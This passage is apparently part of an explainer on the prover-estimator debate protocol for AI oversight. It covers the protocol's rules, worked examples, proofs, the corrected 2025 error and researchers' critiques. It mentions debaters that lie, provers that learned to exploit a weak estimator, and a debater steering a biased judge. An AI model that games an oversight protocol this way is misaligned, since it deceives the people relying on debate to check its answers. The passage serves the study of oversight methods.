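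Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob's job to code review. Reviewers often can't find a bug by reading the code, but they can usually tell from its structure where bugs are likely, and ask for tests there. If Alice's tests cover the code well, Bob can doubt any one of them and still believe that the code works. If her code is so tangled that neither debater can find the bugs, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

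### The rules

The rules below come from the July 2026 revision, which corrected the 2025 version. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a simple program that uses the answers to a claim's subclaims to work out whether the claim is true. They also agree on a number, ρ, which limits how fragile a winning argument can be.

The debate opens with three steps:

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no.
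2. Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
3. A trusted random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no. Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.

Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice looks at Bob's probability for the current claim and bets that it is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
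4. A random draw picks one combination from Bob's distribution, and the agreed program works out whether the current claim would be true in that case. The result is 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. If Alice bet "too low", she gets the result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she bet "too high", she gets the same amount with the opposite sign. "About right" earns nothing.
6. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, which starts from the probability that Bob's distribution gives it.

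After d splits, the human judge settles the remaining claim, and the judge's answer replaces the random draw. The game is zero-sum throughout. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ per round: 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> for the opening answer, 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> for the first bet, and so on up to 1 for the last bet. This protects an honest Alice, because if Bob lies early and is exposed later, he loses more than he gained.

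The human takes part only at the end. In the earlier rounds, Alice's reward depends on the difference between Bob's assessment of a claim and his later assessment of its parts, so she gains if he contradicts himself.

The joint distribution also avoids a problem from the physics debates, where an honest debater could be forced to assume the opponent's false claims. Bob can assign zero probability to two subclaims both being true, and the next round uses only the overall probability of the subclaim Alice picks.

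The last claim may be about a small piece of a long proof that nobody has written out. In that case, another rule requires a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, to supply that piece, so Alice can't tailor it to the branch in dispute.

### Ten intervals and one hidden factor

Suppose Alice claims that a composite number is prime. To keep the debate short, suppose the number's smallest prime factor is one of 1,000 candidates, and pretend that finding it is as hard as factoring RSA-2048. Alice divides the candidates into ten intervals of 100. For each interval, she makes the subclaim that it does not contain the smallest factor, so exactly one of her ten subclaims is false. As before, both debaters know that the number is composite, but neither knows which interval contains the factor.

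Bob gives "the number is prime" a probability of 0. He then assumes that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. Each subclaim therefore gets a probability of 0.9, but the probability that all ten are true is 0, which matches the probability he gave the original claim.

Alice now picks an interval and bets that 0.9 is too low. Nine times in ten the result is 1 and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is 0 and she loses 0.9. On average, in units of that round's stake, she gets

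0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that 0.9 is too high reverses the signs of the gains and losses, so it also earns nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and Irving described a lying Alice's guesses as no better than a coin flip, which is true of their average earnings. In this example she is right nine times in ten, but each correct guess wins her only a ninth of what a wrong one loses.

The debate continues in the same way. Alice splits her interval into ten smaller ones, and Bob spreads the remaining 10% chance of a falsehood over them. With ρ set to 10, the whole debate looks like this:

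| Stage | Claim in dispute | Bob's probability | Chance that the result is 1 | Stake | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | The number is prime | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Round 1 | The number is prime | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Round 2 | The factor is not among these 100 candidates | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Round 3 | The factor is not among these 10 candidates | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0 |
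| Last round | The factor is not this candidate | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

If Alice had said that the number was composite, she would have earned 0.0001 for her opening answer.

Bob needs the joint distribution because Alice could exploit separate probabilities. Ten independent subclaims with a probability of 0.9 each would all be true with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. That contradicts his opening figure of 0, so Alice could bet that 0 was too low and gain 0.35 times the stake. If he raised his opening figure to 0.35, the random draw would agree with her false answer 35% of the time. He could also lower each subclaim to 0.5, since ten independent claims at 0.5 are all true only 0.1% of the time. But nine of the ten subclaims are true, so Alice could pick any of the ten, bet that 0.5 was too low and expect to gain 0.4 times the stake once Bob gave the right figure.

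An even spread works for Bob only if Alice can't find the factor. If she could, she would pick the false subclaim, bet that 0.9 was too high and gain 0.9. The proof therefore lets Bob consult Alice's strategy when he sets his probabilities. If she can tell which interval contains the factor, he can too, and he gives that subclaim a probability of 0.

### Probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth

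The probabilities Bob should give are easy to see in the example. But the theorem has to cover every way Alice might split a claim, including splits where some subclaims are more suspicious than others. Its central idea comes from research on prediction algorithms.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask what it means to give one patient a certain probability of surviving for five years. The patient will either survive or not, and nobody can repeat the experiment. They propose judging an algorithm by whether anyone can tell its predictions from reality. A tester gets a patient's file with an outcome attached. The outcome is either what really happened or a random draw that uses the algorithm's probability. The algorithm passes if, for every test A in some agreed class,

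|P(A accepts a file with the real outcome) − P(A accepts a file with a drawn outcome)| ≤ ε

Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half to die, but no feasible test can tell the two groups apart. An algorithm that gives everyone a 50% chance then passes, even though it is wrong about every patient. Bob's 0.9 is the same kind of number. Each subclaim about an interval is either true or false, but 0.9 is the best estimate available to anyone who can't find the factor.

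Dwork and colleagues proved that when testers can also see the predictions, passing their tests is essentially the same as being calibrated on every group a tester can pick out. For example, about 90% of the cases given a probability of 0.9 within each group must turn out positive. In a debate, Alice picks out groups of subclaims by choosing branches. If Bob's probabilities are calibrated on every group she can pick out, no method of choosing branches will let her gain from her bets.

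They also proved that a predictor needs a size of only about s/ε<sup>2</sup> to pass every test of size s, however complicated reality is. Bob's work therefore depends on how good Alice is at spotting errors, not on how hard her subclaims are. It gets no harder if she splits an easy question into parts that would take centuries to settle.

The size of the construction depends heavily on what testers may see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits the algorithm. The figure of s/ε<sup>2</sup> applies if the board sees only the prediction for each file it receives. If the board may also ask for predictions about other patients of its choice, their construction becomes far larger, with 1/ε<sup>2</sup> in the exponent, and they give evidence that no construction can avoid growth of this general kind. Alice, in the debate proof, is like the board that sees only the predictions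 for its own files, since her tests use only Bob's probabilities for the claims in front of her.

### How the proof constructs an estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt this idea to combinations of q answers. Their construction uses online gradient descent, a method that corrects a guess by a small step after each error. Its total error stays within a known limit even if an adversary chooses the errors. The construction has four steps:

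1. Start by giving every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that can tell Bob's combinations from the true answers by at least δ, on average over all questions.
3. If there is one, make a small correction. Combinations that the test accepts become more likely if the test accepts the truth more often than it accepts Bob's draws, and less likely in the opposite case. Then adjust the results so that they are valid probabilities again.
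4. Repeat until no test succeeds.

Suppose a false claim has two subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and Alice can't tell which. Bob starts by assigning a 25% probability to each of the four combinations of true and false. One test checks whether both subclaims are true. They never are, but they come out that way in 25% of Bob's draws, so the corrections reduce that combination's probability to nearly 0. The same happens with a test of whether both are false. Bob ends up with about 50% on each of the two remaining combinations. Improving further would require a test that finds the false subclaim, and Alice has no such test.

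Because the total error is limited, the process stops after at most 9 × 2<sup>q</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup> corrections, which is 3,600 for two subclaims and a δ of 0.1. The finished Bob consists only of this list of corrections. When a new question arrives, he starts from equal probabilities and repeats the corrections in order, using Alice's strategy to apply each test. He doesn't need the true answers for this. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe this procedure as playing Alice against herself.

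It remains to show that Alice can't profit. Her reward in a round depends on the difference between a result drawn from Bob's new distribution and his earlier probability. This difference can be split into two parts:

- **From the draw to the truth:** If using the true answers to the subclaims instead of Bob's draw changed her average reward by δ or more, the reward itself would be a test that told Bob's answers from the truth. The construction has ruled out all such tests.
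- **From the truth to the earlier probability:** The true answers to the subclaims give the true answer to the current claim. Bob's earlier probability for that claim came from the same construction one round before, so Alice can't gain δ or more by betting on the difference.

Alice therefore gains less than 2δ per round on average. In the last round, the judge's answer is already correct, or at least correct about the evidence that the fresh copy of Alice supplied. Her only other reward is the opening one, which she gets as often as her answer is right, give or take δ.

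Adding this up gives the theorem. For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η

Here η is a margin of error that can be made as small as desired, though a smaller η requires a larger Bob. Alice earns at most η if she is always wrong, and at most 80% of the full opening reward plus η if she answers 80% of questions correctly. These limits hold however badly she splits her claims and however hard the subclaims are. If neither debater knows the answer to the top question and Alice guesses right half the time, she gets about half the reward.

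Bob's size, meaning the number of elementary operations he performs, grows in proportion to

q × 2<sup>3q</sup> × n × d<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>

where n is the length of the question. The corrections account for a factor of 2<sup>2q</sup>. Writing out a probability for all 2<sup>q</sup> combinations accounts for the rest of the exponential part. The depth appears because the margin of error has to cover all the rounds. An earlier method by Dwork and colleagues depends less on the number of combinations, but its predictor also grows with the number of weights in the debaters' neural networks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a new one to avoid that.

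### Why Alice has to move first

The theorem takes Alice's strategy as given and then constructs a strategy for Bob in response. A strategy that beats one lying Alice may lose to another who lies differently. This setup corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium in game theory, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. The leader needs a strategy that does well even when the follower knows it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who always plays rock will lose every game.

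Alice is the leader, meaning she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. If she can answer the subclaims and has an argument stable enough for the chosen ρ, telling the truth earns her at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> against any Bob, so she loses nothing by committing to it. If she commits to lying, she does badly because Bob can respond to her strategy. Bob can't be the leader in this proof because his strategy can't be specified before Alice has chosen hers.

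A second theorem turns this into a statement about accuracy. Choose a small number ε, and let γ be the share of questions that Alice answers wrongly in equilibrium. With 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> as the unit of reward, the argument runs as follows:

1. By being honest, she could earn at least 1 − 2ε. The 2ε allows for questions where she can't answer the subclaims or has no sturdy argument.
2. With her actual strategy, she earns at most 1 − γ, plus ε for the margin of error and ε because Bob's response may fall slightly short of the best one.
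3. In an approximate equilibrium, her actual strategy can be at most ε worse than honesty.

These are compatible only if γ is below 5ε. If ε is 1%, Alice is right about more than 95% of questions.

Step 1 requires that Alice can answer the subclaims on all but at most ε/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> of the questions, and that she has a sturdy argument on all but at most the same fraction. In the example with ten intervals, each limit is one question in a million. The limits have to be this low because Alice can lose nearly a full point in the last round of a single debate, as much as she gains from honest opening answers to 10,000 questions.

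For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her. Bob's probabilities could come from sampling his answer many times, or from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words "true" and "false". They also note that developers could judge success by Alice's average reward, because the theorem limits how high it can be if she often lies. But this works only if Bob responds nearly as well as he can, since a high reward might mean either that Alice is honest or that Bob is weak. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), some provers trained with this protocol learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

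### Finding the estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob only as a step in a proof, and they state that nobody can run the construction. Each correction compares Bob's answers with the true ones, and finding the true ones may take exponential computation. A developer who already had them wouldn't need a debate. The theorem proves that a suitable Bob of limited size exists but doesn't show how to find him. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau asked whether the existence of a small Bob was too weak a result to matter in practice.

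There is some reason to think training could produce the Bob in the theorem. Developers often train neural networks to do things that nobody could program directly, and the protocol provides a training signal that doesn't require the true answers. Bob loses points whenever Alice predicts that he will contradict himself or that the judge will disagree with him. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't prove that training on these points will produce that Bob, or show how many debates it would take. The signal can also be very faint. If Alice bets in every round of the ten-interval debate, luck alone changes her score by about 0.03 per debate, which is more than 300 times the reward for a right opening answer.

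Nor is the Bob in the theorem small in everyday terms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call his effort comparable to Alice's, because it doesn't depend on how hard her subclaims are. But it grows extremely fast with the number of subclaims per claim:

| Subclaims per claim (q) | q × 2<sup>3q</sup> |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 3 | 1,536 |
| 5 | About 164,000 |
| 10 | About 11 billion |
| 20 | About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

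These are upper limits from a proof, and a Bob who exploits regularities in Alice's subclaims could be much smaller. In the ten-interval example, he needs only the rule that exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. The growth is still a problem because sturdy arguments often rest on many pieces of evidence. For a claim supported by a majority of 99 papers, the factor in the table would exceed 10<sup>91</sup>.

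Deeper trees also require a larger Bob, because his size grows with 1/η<sup>2</sup> and the margin η has to be smaller than the honest reward of 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. Otherwise, a liar could earn as much as an honest Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect debate to take less computation than checking all q<sup>d</sup> leaves when ρ is much smaller than q. Because 1/η is squared, this holds in deep trees only if ρ is below roughly the square root of q. They also assume that q is fixed and that the number of leaves is polynomial in the length of the question. The full tree of possible factors of RSA-2048 has about 10<sup>308</sup> leaves, far more than this assumption allows, and the opening reward for a debate about it would be too small to measure.

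### Right on average

The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions. Bob's probabilities pass Alice's tests across all the questions, but they may be far off for any particular one. The accuracy theorem limits how many questions Alice gets wrong, but not which ones. If one code change in 1,000 contains a deliberate security hole, a system that is right about more than 95% of changes could still be wrong about every change that contains one.

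Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought an analysis of averages was necessary, but left open how to make that precise. In October 2026, Li, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems with a guarantee for each question. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. If that sum is more than ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random in proportion to the weights. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1 out of at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them. After d rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, and repeating the debate raises that probability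 as far as the judge's time allows.

In this version, Bob again chooses the branch, but he does so at random. He can calculate his strategy from how the subclaims combine, without knowing which of them are true, and it doesn't depend on how Alice lies. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that neither can do better by being dishonest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when this holds than when one side has to keep adapting to the other.

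In the ten-interval debate, a single error overturns Alice's claim, so every subclaim needs a weight of 1 and the weights sum to 10. If ρ is 10, Bob has a 10% chance of picking each interval and reaches the factor once in 1,000 debates, the same as if he guessed. If ρ is lower, Alice loses as soon as she presents her ten intervals, even if she is honest and the number really is prime.

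## Which true arguments can win in prover-estimator debate?

Prover-estimator debate gives a lying Alice almost no reward. A protocol that never rewarded Alice would do the same, so a useful protocol must also reward her more for honesty than for lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that prover-estimator debate does this if Alice's honest argument is stable enough and she knows the answer to every subclaim in it.

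### How sturdy an argument is

Bob can cast doubt on a true claim by putting a little doubt on each of its parts. Stability limits how far this can take him. A split is ρ-stable if, whatever joint distribution Bob gives for the subclaims,

error on the claim ≤ ρ × largest error on any subclaim

An error is the distance between a probability and the claim's truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The error on the claim comes from running the agreed program on Bob's distribution.

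Suppose a claim needs all three of its subclaims to be true, and they are. Bob can say that at most one is false, with a 10% chance for each. Each subclaim then has an error of 0.1, but the claim has an error of 0.3. He can't make the claim's error more than three times the largest subclaim error, so ρ is 3.

If the claim needs only two of the three subclaims, Bob has to make two of them fail together. He can give each of the three pairs a 5% chance of failing. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so its error is still 0.1, but the error on the claim is now only 0.15. For this split, ρ is 1.5.

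In the later protocol by Li and colleagues, ρ is also the smallest total weight that Bob can give the subclaims, which complexity theorists call "fractional block sensitivity". In the two-out-of-three case, each subclaim needs a weight of one half.

| What the claim needs | Correct answers to the subclaims | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 subclaims | 3 true | 3 |
| All 3 subclaims | At least 1 false | 1 |
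| At least 2 of 3 | 3 true | 1.5 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 2 true, 1 false | 2 |
| A majority of 99 | 99 true | 1.98 |
| A majority of 99 | 66 true | 3.9 |
| A majority of 99 | 50 true | 50 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example about drug studies in which ρ is 4. A majority vote has this value when two-thirds of a large number of studies support the claim. The value depends on the margin, so ρ rises to 50 when only 50 of 99 studies support the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to a routine check in medical reviews, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

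The second row of the table shows that refuting a claim can be much easier than proving it. If Alice says that a claim with three necessary parts is false, she needs to show only that one part is false, and Bob can cast doubt on her answer only by casting as much doubt on whether that part is false.

### Knowing the answer to every subclaim

The other condition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability, is that Alice can answer every subclaim that might come up in her argument and supply the evidence needed at any leaf. It isn't enough for correct answers to exist if Alice can't produce them.

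Suppose the prover wants to show that RSA-2048 is composite. She could split the possible factors into intervals and claim that one of them contains a factor. This argument is as sturdy as possible, with a ρ of 1, but she can't use it because she doesn't know which interval contains the factor. She would have to argue from the steps of a primality test, which she can calculate. If the number were prime, she could answer every interval subclaim, because she would know from the test that no interval contains a factor, but she would then have the difficulty that all those subclaims have to hold.

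In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving explained why the theory needs this condition. Without it, a trick could make almost any argument look sturdy. The trick is to encode the answers to a problem as values of a polynomial, so that each answer can be recovered from many different sets of other values and so has plenty of evidence. But each new value may depend on a huge number of the original answers, so Alice would usually have no way to work it out.

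### How an honest prover beats a lying estimator

An honest Alice gives the right answer at the start. In each round, she correctly bets whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, then follows the subclaim where his error is largest.

Suppose she defends a true claim with three levels of splitting, and every claim needs all three of its subclaims. With ρ set to 3, the stakes on her bets are 1/27, 1/9, 1/3 and 1. Bob falsely gives the top claim a probability of 0.1, an error of 0.9. To stay consistent, he has to put errors of at least 0.3 on some of the subclaims, then 0.1 a level further down, and so on. As long as he does this, her bets earn nothing on average. But at some point he must either tell the truth about the parts of a claim he has doubted or face the judge:

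| Where the truth comes out | Bob's error on the claim in dispute | Stake | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 0.9 | 1/27 | 0.033 |
| Second split | 0.3 | 1/9 | 0.033 |
| Third split | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.033 |
| The judge's ruling | 0.033 | 1 | 0.033 |

Bob gains nothing by waiting, because the stake triples each time his error shrinks to a third. If he had told the truth from the start, Alice would have earned only the opening reward of 1/81, or about 0.012. By lying, he loses nearly three times that amount.

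The general proof follows the same idea. Let e<sub>k</sub> be Bob's error on the disputed claim when k splits remain. Alice's average gain from betting on that claim is her stake, 1/ρ<sup>k</sup>, times the amount by which his new distribution reduces his error. Stability means that the new error is at most ρ times his largest error on a subclaim, and Alice follows that subclaim, so she gains at least

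(e<sub>k</sub> − ρe<sub>k−1</sub>)/ρ<sup>k</sup> = e<sub>k</sub>/ρ<sup>k</sup> − e<sub>k−1</sub>/ρ<sup>k−1</sup>

When these gains are added up over all the splits, everything cancels except the first term, e<sub>d</sub>/ρ<sup>d</sup>, and the last, −e<sub>0</sub>. The judge's ruling then earns her e<sub>0</sub>, which cancels the last term as well. Her opening answer earns (1 − e<sub>d</sub>)/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average, so in total she gets at least

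e<sub>d</sub>/ρ<sup>d</sup> + (1 − e<sub>d</sub>)/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> ≥ 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>

This result, the completeness theorem, holds against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power, because Alice only compares his probabilities with answers she already knows and never has to work out what he is doing.

If the argument is more fragile than the chosen ρ allows, the proof no longer holds. In the earlier debate about 1,000 candidate factors, Alice splits each range into ten. If the number really is prime this time and ρ is 3, an honest Alice should earn at least 0.012. But Bob can say that the number is composite and spread his doubt evenly over the intervals, as he did against a lying Alice. His error shrinks to a tenth with each split, while the stake only triples. By the time the judge rules, Bob gives the last claim a probability of 0.999, and Alice earns only 0.001 for the whole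 debate.

### The price of a fragile argument

Developers can choose a larger ρ to admit more fragile arguments, but the reward for a right answer, 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, then shrinks quickly. The two ways of combining three subclaims show how much this matters in a tree with ten levels:

| | All 3 must hold | At least 2 of 3 must hold |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 3 | 1.5 |
| Leaves | 59,049 | 59,049 |
| ρ<sup>10</sup> | 59,049 | About 58 |
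| Fewest false leaves that make the top claim false | 1 | 1,024 |
| Opening reward for a right answer | 1/177,147 | About 1/86 |

The figure of 58 is the number of leaves divided by the fewest false leaves that can make the top claim false. When two of three subclaims must hold, a false claim has at least two false subclaims, each of those has at least two more below it, and so on. If the top claim is false, then after ten levels at least 1,024 of the 59,049 leaves are false, or about one in 58.

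A step-by-step record gets no such benefit. If Alice splits a record of T steps into halves, both halves must be right, so ρ is 2. Reaching a single step takes d = log<sub>2</sub>T levels of splitting, so ρ<sup>d</sup> is T. A million steps would take about 20 levels, with a ρ<sup>d</sup> of about a million. Splitting the record into ten parts at each level doesn't help, because ρ becomes 10 and ρ<sup>d</sup> is still T. Mathematical proofs are usually like this, since every step has to be right. For such arguments, the protocol saves nothing compared with writing out the whole record.

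Even when ρ<sup>d</sup> is small, the theorem doesn't guarantee a small Bob. The bound on his size is proportional to q × 2<sup>3q</sup> × n × d<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>, and η has to be a small fraction ε of the honest reward, or ε/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. Leaving out n and 1/ε<sup>2</sup>, the case where two of three must hold gives

3 × 2<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>2</sup> × 1.5<sup>22</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup>

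The bound is about a billion operations for a tree with 59,049 leaves. When all three must hold, it is about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

These are upper bounds on the work required, not measurements of it. The proved saving appears only when trees are large enough. For two out of three, the part of the bound that grows exponentially with depth is 2.25<sup>d</sup>, compared with 3<sup>d</sup> leaves. Still leaving out n and 1/ε<sup>2</sup>, the bound drops below the number of leaves at 57 levels, when the tree has more than 10<sup>27</sup> leaves. The theorem is therefore evidence about how the work grows, but it doesn't show that the protocol would take less work than checking everything in a debate of realistic size.

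The saving is easier to see in the protocol by Li and colleagues, which catches a lie in at least one of every ρ<sup>d</sup> debates on average. In the two-out-of-three tree, the judge settles one leaf in each debate, and about 260 debates give a 99% chance of catching a false claim. In a ten-level tree with the drug studies' ρ of 4, the same chance would take almost 5 million debates. That is far fewer than the roughly 10<sup>20</sup> leaves the tree would have with 99 studies under each claim, but no company would pay people to make millions of judgements about one answer.

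The July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate needs stability. Li and colleagues' October paper partly answers this by showing that their limit on checkers that can learn only by querying the judge also holds for sturdier trees, with ρ<sup>d</sup> in place of the number of leaves. In the two-out-of-three tree, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 57 queries. The proofs with one AI in *How to Avoid Debate* rely on a related condition.

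### The error in the 2025 version

The June 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently and used slightly different rules, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit them in the revision.

In the 2025 protocol, Bob gave conditional probabilities. He stated the probability that the first subclaim was true, and a random draw using that probability labeled it true or false. He then stated the probability that the second subclaim was true, assuming that label was correct, and so on. If Alice picked the second subclaim, the next round started from this conditional probability.

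As an example of how this can go wrong, suppose Alice supports a false claim with two subclaims that must both hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the first a 50% chance of being true. If the draw for it comes out "false", he gives the second 100%, since only one can be false. But the draw was only a coin flip, so the second is actually true half the time. Alice takes the second subclaim to the judge, bets that 100% is too high and gains 0.5 on average. If the draw comes out "true", Bob gives the second subclaim 0%, and Alice gains just as much by betting that this is too low.

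Alice has lied and still makes a profit, without knowing where the flaw is. Bob could give the second subclaim 50% regardless of the draw, but then both subclaims would be true a quarter of the time. That contradicts his opinion that the claim is false, and Alice can bet on the contradiction.

The revision's joint distribution solves this because the next round starts from the second subclaim's overall probability. That probability is 50% regardless of the draw, and Alice gains nothing by betting on it.

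| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Bob states | The probability of each subclaim, given the draws so far | A joint distribution over all the subclaims |
| Where the next round starts | The conditional probability | The overall probability |
| What stability requires | Errors must shrink on the way up, so ρ is below 1 | Errors may grow by a factor of at most ρ, which is 1 or more |
| Three subclaims that must all hold | Not allowed | Allowed, with ρ = 3 |
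| Exponential factor in Bob's size | 2<sup>2q</sup> | 2<sup>3q</sup> |
| Share of questions Alice may get wrong | Below 4ε | Below 5ε |
| Independent evidence | A theorem turns it into stable arguments | No such theorem |

The two definitions use ρ on different scales, so values of ρ can't be compared between versions. Under the old definition, shifting every conditional probability by less than some fixed ε had to change the verdict by less than ρε. An argument that needs three true subclaims to all hold fails this test because small errors in their probabilities add up.

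### What happened to voting over independent evidence

The old definition was so strict that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to show that at least some interesting arguments met it, which they did in 2025 by using independent evidence. Suppose that for every human judgement in a proof, Alice can offer many separate pieces of evidence, each very likely to point to the right answer whatever the others show. She can then replace each judgement with a majority vote over the evidence. Repeating the vote at every level of the proof, with fresh evidence each time, corrects errors before they can accumulate. John von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

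Under the old definition, majority voting made errors much less likely. If Bob gave each of three pieces of evidence a 90% chance of being right whatever the others showed, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single piece. More votes would reduce the error further.

Under the new definition, Bob may also say that the pieces of evidence fail together. He can give each piece a 90% chance and the majority only an 85% chance, as in the earlier example with pairs, so the error grows from 10% to 15%. For an odd number k of pieces that all support the claim, ρ for the vote is 2k/(k + 1), which is 1 for a single piece, 1.5 for three and almost 2 for 99. Extra votes therefore make the argument slightly more fragile by this measure.

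Voting can't fix a fragile argument either. A claim with three necessary parts has a ρ of 3. If each part is supported by a vote over three pieces of evidence, the claim rests on nine subclaims and its ρ rises to 4.5. The revision no longer contains the section on independent evidence, and this increase shows why it could not simply keep the old construction.

Only a more modest version of the 2025 result remains. Some arguments are naturally sturdy because they rest on many pieces of evidence with a wide margin, and for these ρ<sup>d</sup> can be far below the number of leaves. The pieces don't have to be independent, since ρ depends only on how the answers combine. But there is no longer a general method for making fragile arguments sturdy, and no theorem establishes how many true claims have a sturdy argument.

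Independence still matters, because a vote can be stable but wrong if all the evidence shares a flaw. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a short forum post whose author asks specialists to check it, works out how bad this can be for the 2025 construction. Suppose each of 99 pieces of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in 10<sup>20</sup> cases. If they all rely on one source that is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, even with a million pieces. Someone who checks the pieces one at a time sees the same error rate in both cases. If the errors have a correlation of even 0.01, any amount of evidence is worth no more than about 100 independent pieces.

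Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that their protocol couldn't check independence, which would have to be established another way, and warned that safety depended on it. With voting, correlated evidence could make a false answer win, whereas without voting a failure of stability could only make an honest Alice lose. Dropping the voting construction removed that danger from the theorem, but a judge who accepts "most studies support this" as a good reason still has to worry about it.

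### Did the protocol solve the original problem?

Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's June 2025 announcement of the protocol. She praised the mathematics but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions. She also called the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading and expected it to change, but the revision kept it.

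Pfau asked Barnes why she wasn't more impressed. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. If so, he said, the result should still be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes confirmed this, but said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano.

The trees that Barnes and Christiano drew for honest physics arguments had around 30 questions each. If all 30 answers must be right and Alice presents them in one split, ρ is 30. That is manageable for such a small tree, but Bob can give each answer a 3.3% chance of error, and Alice then gains only if the judge can distinguish a 96.7% chance of being right from certainty. Their human judges would have struggled with a difference that small. The protocol also needs an argument whose subclaims Alice can answer and a person can judge,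 and a model that learns to translate without seeing any translations may have no such argument. The protocol deals well with the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime, but that doesn't show that an honest debater can win with a true claim.

One of her objections applies only to the 2025 definition. She understood it, reasonably at the time, to require that the error on a claim be smaller than the largest error on its parts, and concluded that it ruled out every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all of its steps. The revised definition allows such arguments, and an honest Alice can win with them if ρ is large enough. But ρ<sup>d</sup> is then as large as the number of leaves, so using these arguments is rarely worthwhile. Her conclusion about the original examples doesn't depend on either definition. Li and colleagues' lower bound has since strengthened that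 conclusion by showing that a better protocol couldn't avoid this problem while human judgement remains a black box.

Irving said that an honest argument must be stable and compact, and that Alice must know the answers. He didn't claim that the hard cases were solved. According to the earlier announcement, the paper also left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

Pfau thought this was a priority to study. He expected language models to carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to looser questions anyway, so he thought the value of debate depended on how many resources it takes to make that more reliable. He proposed a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking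 the steps doesn't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue about what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like. Since the correction, such a test would not have to look for independence, but it would have to measure how many of the honest debater's points can be wrong before the conclusion no longer holds.

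## What must be true of the judge and the debaters?

The theorems about these protocols assume that the judge's answers are correct and that Bob can consult Alice's strategy. They don't cover why Alice picks one good split of a claim over another, or what the system does after training. A developer who wants to rely on debate has to justify all of this separately.

### A biased judge

Random mistakes by the judge average out over many debates, but a systematic mistake recurs whenever the same kind of question comes up, and Alice can learn to steer debates towards such questions.

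In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner imagined a judge who finds claims with a positive tone probable and claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks the branch, so she controls the tone. Bob could try to predict the judge's answers and give those as his probabilities, but the answers may be inconsistent with each other, and Alice can exploit the inconsistencies.

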